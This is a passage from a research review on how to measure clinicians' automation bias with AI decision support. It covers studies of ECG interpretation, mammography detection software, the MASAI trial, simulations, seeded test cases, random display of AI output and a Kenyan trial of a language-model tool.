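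The errors led to more than wrong prescriptions. In the hospital study, 90 patients had unnecessary tests and 43 left with a final diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation. Swedish doctors sent ten patients to an emergency department and one for cardioversion, a procedure that resets the heart's rhythm. Lindow and colleagues found no major bleeding among the 12 patients who wrongly took anticoagulants, but this is weak reassurance because, at the usual rate they quote of about three to four major bleeds per 100 patients per year, fewer than one would be expected among 12 patients taking the drugs for a year.

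These studies show that physicians act on wrong automated advice when real patients are involved. They are less useful for estimating automation bias, because nobody knows how the same physicians would have read the tracings without the computer. In about half of the Swedish cases, the irregular rhythm came from extra heartbeats, which a general practitioner might mistake for atrial fibrillation even without the computer. In the four older experiments that Goddard pooled, clinicians without software made nearly four-fifths as many errors as those who saw wrong advice. If that ratio held in Sweden, which no one has shown, the computer would account for about eight of the 36 uncorrected readings.

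The records also reveal only commission errors. Both teams started from tracings that the computer had labelled as fibrillation or flutter, so they could not find patients whose abnormal rhythm both the computer and the doctor had missed. Finding those omission errors would require rereading a large sample of tracings in which the computer had found neither rhythm.

Physicians do not seem to have done better in the experiments than at work. They left 24% of wrong readings uncorrected in one field study and 47% in the other, and Lindow and colleagues cite a third, hospital-based study in which the figure was 15%. In Tsai's electrocardiogram experiment, only 48% of physicians' interpretations were correct when they saw a wrong computer reading. In Hillson's experiment, 24% of physicians corrected one of the two wrong readings and 10% corrected the other. These figures are hard to compare, however,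 because the experimenters selected their tracings, perhaps for difficulty, and the physicians differed in training. Physicians at work could also take the patient's pulse, look at an older tracing or ask somebody. In nine of the Swedish cases the doctor consulted a cardiologist, who corrected the diagnosis every time.

As in experiments, the rate of uncorrected errors depends on the denominator. The 36 uncorrected readings are 47% of the wrong readings with a recorded interpretation, but less than 4% of all the readings of fibrillation or flutter. A Swedish physician who accepted every such reading would have been right 91% of the time. The software was wrong in 34% of its flutter readings, compared with 7% for fibrillation, so a physician who knew this could have focused mostly on checking the 80 patients with suspected flutter. In one case the software mistook movement of the patient's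 left leg for flutter waves, although the signal recorded between the two arms did not show them.

Researchers could combine these records with Soh and colleagues' method. They would take tracings that the computer had misread, including ones that the physicians had corrected, and later test the same physicians on them, showing the computer's reading on only some. This would estimate how many errors the wrong readings caused in the test. Comparing the physicians' test answers with their original decisions would show whether they accept wrong readings equally often at work. The study would need many more than 77 cases, and probably several hospitals, but it would not expose any patient to a new error.

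### How computer-aided detection performed in routine screening

Computer-aided detection for mammograms is the best-documented case of decision support that looked good in the laboratory but disappointed in practice. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015), American radiologists used it for less than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. The public insurer Medicare began paying more for its use in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients.

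In *Influence of computer-aided detection on performance of screening mammography*, Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007) examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which introduced computer-aided detection software between 1998 and 2002. Lehman and colleagues later studied 625,625 digital mammograms read between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists had used the software to read about four-fifths of them. The table shows the results at the seven facilities before and after they introduced the software, and the results of the later study without and with it.

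| | Fenton: before | Fenton: after | Lehman: without | Lehman: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

At the seven facilities, radiologists recalled more healthy women with the software, and the number of biopsies rose by about 20%. Sensitivity also rose, but the increase could have been due to chance. In the later study, the software made no detectable difference to sensitivity or specificity. Radiologists using it found slightly more ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer confined to the milk ducts, but no more invasive cancers. Lehman and colleagues found the same when they left out each radiologist's first year of using the software, so inexperience with it does not explain the result.

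AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reports more favorable evidence from practice, a 2008 study by Gromet in which computer-aided detection raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls. All three studies were observational, so differences between clinics, patients or periods could have affected their results. Still, if computer-aided detection did little for accuracy in most clinics, it is a less convincing explanation for why Gur and colleagues' radiologists did better at work.

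Lehman and colleagues attribute the software's early promise partly to what the laboratory studies measured, which was whether it could mark known cancers on selected mammograms. It did this well, but a patient benefits only if the radiologist acts on the right mark and ignores the wrong ones. On the most optimistic estimate, the software would help a radiologist find one extra cancer in every 1,000 women while producing between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks. A radiologist who has to dismiss thousands of marks for each useful one may well dismiss the useful one too. An enriched reader study contains far more useful marks, so readers have much less reason to develop this habit. Some reader studies did give an early warning. A large one using digital mammograms found that the marks had no effect on radiologists' interpretations.

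The closest result to automation bias in routine screening comes from 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without it. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without it, which is the kind of loss omission errors would cause.

The results from the 107 radiologists, however, are weaker evidence than they seem. These radiologists often used the software at one workplace and not at another, so the patients and equipment may have differed. They read only 45,990 mammograms without it, which would have included about 230 cancers at the study's overall cancer rate. A difference of six percentage points is then about 15 cancers. The analysis also did not separate cancers the software marked from those it missed, and only a drop in detection confined to the unmarked cancers would point clearly to automation bias. Lehman and colleagues advise caution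 about the result.

### A large trial of newer AI

More recent AI has done better in a randomised trial. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial assigned 105,934 women in the Swedish screening programme to either AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the results of the trial's main analyses.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
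|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that appears between a clear mammogram and the next screening. The rate matters because finding more cancers at screening would be of doubtful benefit if the extra ones were harmless and the dangerous ones still surfaced later. If the two groups were equal in size, the rates correspond to about 82 women with AI and 93 without it. A difference of 11 women could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates ran from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its aim of showing that AI support did not make interval cancers meaningfully more common. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women were treated for cancers that would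 never have harmed them.

AI support also reduced the reading workload by 44%. MASAI therefore compared two ways of organising a screening programme, and its results do not isolate how AI affects the same radiologist's reading of the same mammogram. An earlier trial had a similar limitation. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) compared one reader using detection software with two readers working without it, so the number of readers changed along with the software.

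### Why a net benefit can coexist with automation bias

MASAI's result may seem to conflict with the reader study by Taib and colleagues, in which sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on the cancers that a commercial system had missed. Both can be true, because the trial averaged over all cancers and the 39% concerns only those on which the AI failed. Let *q* be the share of cancers that an AI misses, *g* the number of percentage points by which sensitivity rises on the cancers it marks, and *l* the number by which sensitivity falls on the cancers it misses. The overall change in sensitivity is

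(1 − *q*)*g* − *ql*.

In Taib and colleagues' study, readers' sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points on cancers that the AI missed. Suppose that it falls just as much in a screening programme, and that the AI misses 10% of cancers (an invented figure). Wrong advice would then make readers miss 3.2 more cancers in every 100. A gain of 3.6 points on the other 90 would offset that loss. For overall sensitivity to rise by 6.7 points, as it did in MASAI, the gain on those 90 would have to be 11 points. A trial like MASAI could therefore show improved sensitivity overall even if readers had severe automation bias on the cancers that the AI missed.

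The harm from AI errors would be much easier to notice if the AI failed more often. In Taib and colleagues' set, the software had missed 35% of the cancers, and readers would have needed a gain of about 17 points on the remaining cancers to offset the harm. A reader study with that many AI errors can make software look harmful overall even if it would help in a clinic. Conversely, a study with only a few AI errors may show a large benefit that disappears at a hospital where the AI performs poorly.

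An experiment that measures responses to wrong advice gives an estimate of *l*. To predict the net benefit, a hospital also needs to know how often the AI is wrong on its own patients and how much the AI helps when it is right. It needs the same figures for healthy patients, because false alarms lead to biopsies, and it must judge how many false alarms are acceptable for finding one extra cancer. The estimate of *l* may itself change when errors become rare, or when a second reader sees the mammogram. None of these figures measures whether clinicians lose unaided skill after long use of AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a before-and-after colonoscopy study in which this may have happened. Doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of procedures before AI was routinely introduced and 22.4% afterwards.

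A trial of net benefit cannot replace an automation bias experiment. Researchers running a trial such as MASAI could identify the interval cancers to which the AI had given a low score. But they would not know which of these a radiologist would have found unaided without a comparison, such as randomly hiding the AI's output for some women. Without that comparison, a trial may support introducing the software but offers little guidance on how to display its output or train its users.

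An average improvement can also obscure harm to some patients. If AI led radiologists in a hypothetical screening programme to find 12 cancers they would have missed and to miss four they would have found, the programme would find eight more cancers overall, but four women would be worse off. If the AI fails mostly on one type of cancer or one group of patients, those patients may be worse off even though screening has improved overall. These harms are visible only when results are reported separately for the cases the AI got wrong.

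Measures against automation bias also need to be tested with both correct and wrong advice. A warning might make radiologists half as responsive to the AI, whether it is right or wrong. In the example where the AI misses 10% of cancers, the loss in sensitivity on those cancers would then fall from 32 points to 16, but the gain on the others would also fall, from 11 points to 5.5. The overall improvement in sensitivity would drop from 6.7 points to about 3.4. In an experiment that included only wrong advice, the warning would look like a success, although the programme would find fewer cancers with it than without it.

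## Running experiments inside or close to clinical work

Clinical records and large trials seldom show how clinicians would have judged the same patients without the AI's advice. Experiments can, and researchers can run them much closer to clinical work than most reader studies and vignettes. The closer an experiment is to clinical work, the more each observation costs and the harder it is to keep advice the researchers know is wrong from affecting patients' care.

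In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 250 physicians to write treatment plans from fixed case summaries, a task still far from real clinical work. Each physician planned for nine patients: three unaided, three with a search tool and three with an AI system that used the same reference material. The plans scored 53.4 out of 100 unaided, 61.1 with the search tool and 66.3 with the AI. The search condition is worth copying because it suggests that access to the reference material could account for more than half of the AI's apparent benefit. But the scores describe whole plans, so they don't show how physicians responded to the AI's mistakes.

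### Full records and optional advice

Experiments can come somewhat closer to clinical practice by giving participants the patient's full record and letting them decide whether to consult the AI. Researchers load anonymised records into a copy of the hospital's software, where participants can open notes, test results and old letters. The software logs every page they open, when they ask the AI for advice and what they decide.

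Participants who work from real patient records have to find the relevant facts themselves, whereas in a vignette those facts have already been selected. But researchers have to remove identifying details from every document and check that no later letter gives away the diagnosis. Each case also takes longer, so each participant completes fewer.

When participants choose whether to consult the AI, the main risk is that they do not ask for advice in the cases where it is wrong. Suppose 40 clinicians each have five cases with wrong advice available, and they ask for it 60% of the time (invented numbers). The researchers get 120 responses to wrong advice instead of 200. They cannot compare clinicians who asked with those who did not, because people ask when a case is hard. The fair comparison is between everyone who could consult the AI and a randomised group who could not. If wrong advice raises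 the error rate by 20 percentage points among those who read it, offering it to everyone raises the overall rate by 12 points. Dividing 12 by 0.6 gives the 20-point effect among those who read the advice, as long as the offer does not affect people who don't ask for it.

Real records also help researchers find realistic errors. For *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first ran an AI system on the records of 6,928 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its recommendations were better than the original treatment overall but significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex decisions with this imperfect advice. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if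 they had always followed the advice, so they evidently rejected or improved on much of it. Neither figure measures how well physicians decide without advice, so the comparison does not show whether the advice made their decisions better or worse.

Before recruiting anyone, researchers can rehearse an experiment with simulated users. In *SimClinician*, Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025) programmed "synthetic psychologists" to accept, change or defer an AI's assessments of depression and trauma. Adding a confirmation step raised acceptance by 23%. The program's rules turn unlikely overrides into acceptances, so the result is weak evidence of how real psychologists would behave. Researchers can still use such a rehearsal to find broken buttons and gaps in the log with little effort.

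### Simulated wards

In a high-fidelity simulation, participants examine a mannequin or an actor in a room equipped like a ward. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, a 2024 study, describes a simulated intensive care unit with six sepsis patients. Physicians reviewed each patient's data and examined a mannequin. An experimenter playing the bedside nurse then asked them what fluids and blood-pressure drugs to give over the next hour. The AI's recommendations were safe for some patients and unsafe for others. The researchers had tested the cases on other doctors, whose judgements agreed with the safe and unsafe ratings 93% of the time.

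The physician in such a simulation has to examine somebody and answer a waiting colleague, which a written case doesn't require. Researchers can also reproduce a rare and dangerous event as often as they like. But the sessions are expensive. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a 2025 simulation study, 38 physicians took part for about an hour each. An hour with six patients leaves room for only a few pieces of wrong advice, so the result depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose. The person playing the nurse can also spoil the experiment by hesitating before reading out an unsafe recommendation, so ideally that person should not know which advice is wrong.

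Researchers can also run simulations in the participants' own workplace. *Using clinical simulation to study how to improve quality and safety* (Lamé and Dixon-Woods, 2020) cites unannounced simulations during normal shifts in an emergency department, which exposed hidden hazards. The equipment, layout and colleagues are real, but the exercise may delay the care of patients nearby. Recruitment can be difficult in either setting. In one simulation study of tired anaesthetists, only 21 of the 100 people approached agreed to take part.

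Lamé and Dixon-Woods also describe a case in which a more realistic test produced a different result. In an on-screen experiment, a new system of drug labels had reduced errors. When nurses prepared drugs in a simulated medicine room, the new labels made them faster but did not significantly change the error rate. The rate was already low, which left little room for improvement, and the study had no control group. Still, a hospital that relied on the on-screen result might have expected a reduction in errors that the simulation did not show.

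Lamé and Dixon-Woods suggest applying the causal relationship found in a simulation to clinical practice, but not the size of the effect. For automation bias, a simulation could show that unsafe advice changes what intensive care physicians prescribe, but it would be a weak basis for predicting how many prescriptions would change in a year.

### Which kinds of realism are worth paying for

In a usability study, Marcilly and colleagues tested whether a lifelike simulation reveals more errors than a simple test. They changed the environment, scenario, patient's involvement and software all at once. In the lifelike version, participants treated the situation as real while a researcher watched through one-way glass and gave instructions by loudspeaker. In the simple version, they looked at screenshots and told a researcher in the room what they would do. Each of the 30 participants completed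 five scenarios in both versions, with the order varied, and received €150 for about 70 minutes.

The lifelike version produced slightly fewer errors than the simple one (14 against 17). Every type of error found in the lifelike version also appeared in the simple one, which revealed one additional type. But 16 of the 30 participants made no errors in either version, so the study could have detected only a large difference. The researchers suggest that the results were similar because the task consisted mostly of interpreting a display, and the screenshots looked like the real monitor.

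Because four features changed together, the study cannot show which of them matter. Two could have cancelled each other out, for example if the lifelike room made participants more careful and the more demanding scenario made them more error-prone. Researchers could separate two features with four groups, in which participants work in either a mock ward or an office and have either one patient or several competing for their attention. If competing patients raised the rate of automation bias equally in both rooms, later studies could do without the mock ward. Testing every combination of four features would take 16 groups, which few teams have the resources to run.

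The limited evidence, mainly from Soh and colleagues' mammography tests, favours prioritising the information given to clinicians over the realism of the room. A realistic room probably matters more when the clinician has to handle equipment, examine a patient or talk to a colleague before deciding. None of these studies measured automation bias, so these priorities are a reasonable guess.

### Live patients in a controlled session

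Some AI systems analyse an image that the user has just made. In *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules*, Edström, Makouei and colleagues (2025) tested one such system by having 20 people scan the same five patients. Each patient had a thyroid nodule (a lump in the gland), and one nodule was cancerous. The operators were eight medical students, three junior doctors and nine senior trainees who used ultrasound every week.

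The patients lay at five stations, each with its own ultrasound machine, and the operators moved from one to the next every ten minutes. At each station, the operator scanned the nodule and graded it on a European scale, which clinicians use along with the nodule's size to decide whether to take a biopsy. The operator then froze the image that seemed to represent the nodule best and ran S-Detect, a commercial AI program, on it. The program labelled the nodule possibly benign or possibly malignant, and the operator graded it again.

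The AI was right 71.3% of the time on average, but its accuracy ranged from 40% for some operators to 100% for others. The patients and machines were the same for everyone, so the differences came from the images each operator took. The AI diagnosed the cyst correctly every time, one of the benign nodules 55% of the time, and the cancer 15% of the time.

Earlier studies of S-Detect did not show this variation because highly experienced operators scanned the patients and picked the best image for the AI. A reader study using such images gives every participant the same AI output. In a clinic, the person who has to notice the AI's error may also have caused it by choosing a poor view. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, cite the experiment as evidence that interpreting curated images differs from acquiring them, and list probe pressure, focus and choice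 of view among the factors that can change the AI's input.

The range from 40% to 100%, or two to five correct diagnoses out of five patients, could be due to chance and does not show that some operators reliably get better results from the AI. If all operators had the same chance of a correct diagnosis for any given patient, at the rates found in the experiment, roughly one in 26 would still get only two right and one in 14 would get all five right, so a range this wide among 20 operators would be unsurprising. The AI was also no more accurate for senior trainees than for students, although experts rated the trainees' scanning much more highly. Each operator would need to scan many more patients to show whether some people consistently produce images that mislead the AI.

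Operators changed their biopsy recommendation after seeing the AI's diagnosis in 11 of 90 assessments, seven times from right to wrong and four times from wrong to right. The seven are not necessarily negative consultations, because the AI's diagnosis may have been correct. Experts had judged that four of the five nodules needed a biopsy, and three of those four turned out to be benign. An operator who dropped a biopsy recommendation after the AI correctly called one of these three benign would have switched from right to wrong on correct advice. The AI gave a diagnosis, but the operator had to decide whether to biopsy. This mismatch is a realistic problem that a count of right and wrong advice would miss.

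A controlled session lets researchers test several operators on the same living patient, which is otherwise almost impossible. But each patient must tolerate 20 scans in a row, so few take part. Five volunteers cannot represent everyone with a thyroid nodule, however many operators scan them.

### Errors seeded into real work

All of these participants know that they are in an experiment. Researchers can avoid this by placing a seeded error (an output they know to be wrong) among the real outputs in a clinician's ordinary work.

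Airports already test their security staff in a similar way. In threat image projection, a computer adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The system records the screener's response, and the screener gets feedback. Screeners therefore see threats more often, and the airport can measure how many each screener finds. Many European airports retrain screeners who find too few and require them to pass a test before they return to work.

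The method depends on the false threats looking real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images from a European airport. After adjustment for how the images were sampled, 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and in others it lay where no attacker would hide it. These problems affected 65% of images of loose items in trays and 8% of images of bags. A screener could learn to spot such flaws and score well without getting better at finding weapons.

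Evans and colleagues set a medical precedent by hiding 100 mammograms in routine screening. They gave each case a fictitious name, identity number and history, and blocked it from producing an official report. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only if they tried to enter a final abnormal report, and none reported recognising one beforehand. The researchers suggest that hospitals could use the method for routine quality checks. However, they inserted cancers to study the effect of rarity and did not test how radiologists respond to wrong advice.

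Adapting the method to automation bias would be fairly simple. Researchers would take an old case with a proven diagnosis, attach a wrong AI output and put the case in the queue under a fictitious name. Other clinicians would receive the same case without the AI output, to show how often people make the error unaided. Using a fictitious patient is much safer than altering the AI's output for a real one, because if the block failed, the false report would not be about a real person.

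Fictitious cases work best for mammograms, tissue samples and electrocardiograms, which clinicians often read without meeting the patient. They would not work on a ward, where a doctor would go to look for the patient. Even in radiology, someone has to be ready to answer if the clinician reading the image phones the fictitious patient's doctor.

Seeding too many errors would make clinicians suspicious. Evans and colleagues added only seven or eight cases per radiologist over nine months, and at that rate a study needs many clinicians or a long time. Airports give screeners immediate feedback to make them more watchful after a miss, but researchers who tell clinicians about each error will change the behaviour they are trying to measure. They can wait until the end of the study, provided the delay endangers nobody. Clinicians who know about the seeding may assume that a strange output is a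 test and treat it casually, so researchers should tell them to handle every case as real.

### Showing the AI's output at random

Researchers can study an AI's natural errors by running it on every case, randomly deciding whether the clinician sees the output, and storing the hidden outputs.

In an invented example, a hospital runs an AI on 20,000 cases and shows the output in half of them. The AI is wrong in 2% of cases.

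| | AI shown | AI hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' errors when the AI was wrong | 60 of 200 (30%) | 36 of 200 (18%) |
| Clinicians' errors when the AI was right | 392 of 9,800 (4%) | 588 of 9,800 (6%) |
| All errors | 452 of 10,000 | 624 of 10,000 |

Showing the wrong outputs added 24 errors, and showing the right ones removed 196, so the AI prevented 172 errors overall. The harm from wrong advice was 12 percentage points. If the judgements are independent, the 95% margin of error is

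1.96 × √[(0.30 × 0.70)/200 + (0.18 × 0.82)/200],

or about 8 points. The true harm could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 20 points. Even 20,000 cases give a rough answer when only 400 of the outputs are wrong.

The design measures both benefit and harm in real patients, with the errors the AI actually makes and at the rate it makes them. It also requires someone to determine which outputs were incorrect, and this is the step where the design can most easily go wrong.

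Suppose every wrong output in the example is a missed disease, and the hospital learns about only half of the diseases its clinicians miss, when symptoms appear later. With the AI shown, researchers would know about all 140 diseases that clinicians caught but only 30 of the 60 they missed, so the error rate would seem to be 30 of 170, or 18%. With the AI hidden, it would seem to be 18 of 182, or 10%. The AI would appear to raise the error rate by 8 percentage points instead of 12.

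Unequal checking can exaggerate the harm instead. If showing the AI led to extra reviews that uncovered all 60 misses, while half of the misses in the other group stayed hidden, the measured miss rates would be 30% and 10%, an apparent harm of 20 percentage points. Researchers therefore need to establish the correct answers with the same tests and length of follow-up in both groups. The experts who judge the cases should not know whether the clinician saw the AI's output.

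Checking all 20,000 cases may cost too much. Researchers could review every case in which the clinician's decision differed from the AI's stored output, plus a random tenth of the cases in which they agreed. Each error found in the random tenth would count as ten. This saves a lot of work but makes the estimate less precise, because the number of errors the clinician and the AI share is estimated from a sample.

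Clinicians may also misread a missing output, as some seem to have done in the respiratory survey by Jabbour and colleagues. A short notice that the output is shown or withheld at random might reduce this problem, although a similar notice did not prevent it in that survey. Randomising clinicians instead of cases avoids the problem, but differences between clinicians then make the results less precise.

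### Language-model support in Kenyan clinics

A large live trial of language-model support took the second approach and randomised clinicians. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. Clinical officers complete a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The officers in the trial treated 9,691 enrolled patients between April and July 2025.

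AI Consult used GPT-4o, a recent OpenAI model at the time, to read the notes as the clinician typed them. It showed a green signal if it found no problem, yellow for minor concerns and red for critical ones. The clinician could accept, change or ignore its suggestions.

Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Independent experts reviewed 2,000 sets of notes and rated the diagnoses and treatment plans more highly in the AI group.

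These comparisons combine the effects of right and wrong advice, as MASAI's did. The trial came closer to measuring automation bias in a review of 1,000 red alerts. A panel of six family physicians rated 918 of the outputs as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573, and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinicians' decisions to follow or reject the advice justified in only 284 cases.

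Agweyu and colleagues therefore recorded some responses to wrong advice and charted them alongside the ratings. But 42 outputs are too few to estimate a rate precisely, and nobody knows what the clinicians would have done without the alert. The review also covered only red alerts, so it could not find patients with serious problems who received a green signal, the cases in which omission errors would occur.

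Many of the AI's outputs were good, but clinicians fully followed few of them, so ignoring sound advice may have been a bigger problem in these clinics than following bad advice. The panel's ratings leave this uncertain, partly because its members had to read the AI's advice to judge it, and the advice may have influenced them too.

The trial also shows how hard it is to keep the two groups apart in a working clinic. A configuration error gave some clinicians in the control group access to AI Consult, which led to 45 recorded violations. In another 306 encounters, more than one clinical officer treated the patient. The researchers excluded 254 encounters from the main analysis because they could not be sure which group the patient belonged in.

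According to Agweyu and colleagues, an earlier study of about 40,000 encounters in the same clinics linked a nearly identical tool to better notes and fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. This finding is also evidence of an overall benefit, but it does not show how clinicians respond when the tool is wrong.

### Logs of accepted and overridden advice

Once software is in use, its logs can show how clinicians behave over months or years, which a one-hour session cannot do. Turchi and colleagues called for studies of this length. Li and Wang recommend recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result, the final decision, any overrides and the model version.

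The version of a tool can affect how often clinicians follow its advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda Health, which runs the Kenyan clinics, moved from fixed decision trees to an early language-model assistant and then to a redesigned AI Consult. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, a 2026 study of an earlier version, clinicians had to press a button and choose one of four prompts. The version in the trial gave feedback automatically. If clinicians followed the advice more often with one version than the other, the design could be the reason, even if their trust in AI stayed the same.

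To detect automation bias, researchers need to know how often clinicians accepted an AI's wrong outputs. A high overall acceptance rate is not evidence of it. Suppose clinicians accept 80% of the AI's outputs in the first month and 95% a year later (invented numbers). They may have stopped checking, but they may also have learned that the AI is usually right, or the hospital may have installed a better model. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a 2026 study of the same clinics, reviewed past outputs from routine use. Such a review is a necessary first step, but it has to be large if errors are rare.

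Most software also doesn't record what the clinician thought before the advice appeared. If a clinician reads a suggested diagnosis and types it in by hand, the log may not show that they accepted it. Hospitals could make their logs much more informative by randomly hiding the output in, for example, one case in 20 for as long as they use the software. These cases would show how clinicians perform without advice over time, and a steady decline in that performance could be an early sign of lost skill.

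### Consent, interception and stopping

The rules for approving these studies vary. Marcilly and colleagues' usability study was exempt from ethical review under French law, while the intensive care simulation in London needed approval from both the university and the national research authority. In Kenya, an ethics committee approved the trial, but the medical device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit. Researchers should not take such a decision as a sign that a study is harmless.

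Seeding errors requires some concealment, because clinicians would behave differently if they knew which cases were tests. They can still consent to receive unidentified test cases over a stated period. The 14 radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study gave written consent before it began. Researchers should explain each seeded case afterwards and keep individual results from managers, unless participants agreed otherwise. If managers could see the results, clinicians who feared retraining or dismissal would have good reason to refuse, and those who agreed might be unusually confident.

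Randomly showing or hiding the software's output affects real patients, so the case for consent is stronger. In a Kenyan study, research assistants obtained written consent before each consultation and explained that an AI tool would assist clinicians. Patients did not know which group they were in. A hospital should also ask whether hiding the output is fair. Hiding it is easiest to defend before the hospital has adopted the software, when nobody yet knows whether it helps.

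Someone must be responsible for intercepting every seeded error before it affects care. The software can automatically block reports on seeded cases, but researchers should first test the block on harmless dummy cases and name a person who can act if it fails. That person must be on duty whenever seeded cases are in the queue, including at night.

The study also needs stopping rules. In the Kenyan trial, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial. Investigators had to report serious events to the board within 48 hours of learning of them. Such a review is good at catching individual cases of serious harm but cannot detect automation bias early. In the random-display example, the first 1,000 cases would contain about ten wrong outputs in each half, with perhaps three errors where the AI was shown and two where it was hidden.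 A sensible rule would stop the seeding at once if any false output reached a real patient's record. For random display, the board also needs a rule for ending the study if the AI proves clearly beneficial, because hiding it would then cause avoidable errors.

### Reporting an early live study

DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for the first small studies of AI decision support in live clinical use. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups contributed to it, and it focuses on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. The checklist, reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones, covering details such as who will use the system, for which patients and at what point in their care.

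Two related guidelines, SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, cover larger trials. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a 2026 review, explains that SPIRIT-AI applies to a trial's plan and CONSORT-AI to the report of its results, including an analysis of the AI's errors. The review recommends documenting how clinicians review, override or act on the AI's recommendations, and doing so from the start, before its accuracy is established.

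Following these guidelines makes a study easier to judge but does not ensure that it can measure automation bias. Researchers could complete every item of DECIDE-AI and still have no unaided decisions to compare with the aided ones. They need to plan that comparison before the first patient enrols, because they cannot reconstruct afterwards what a clinician would have decided without the advice.
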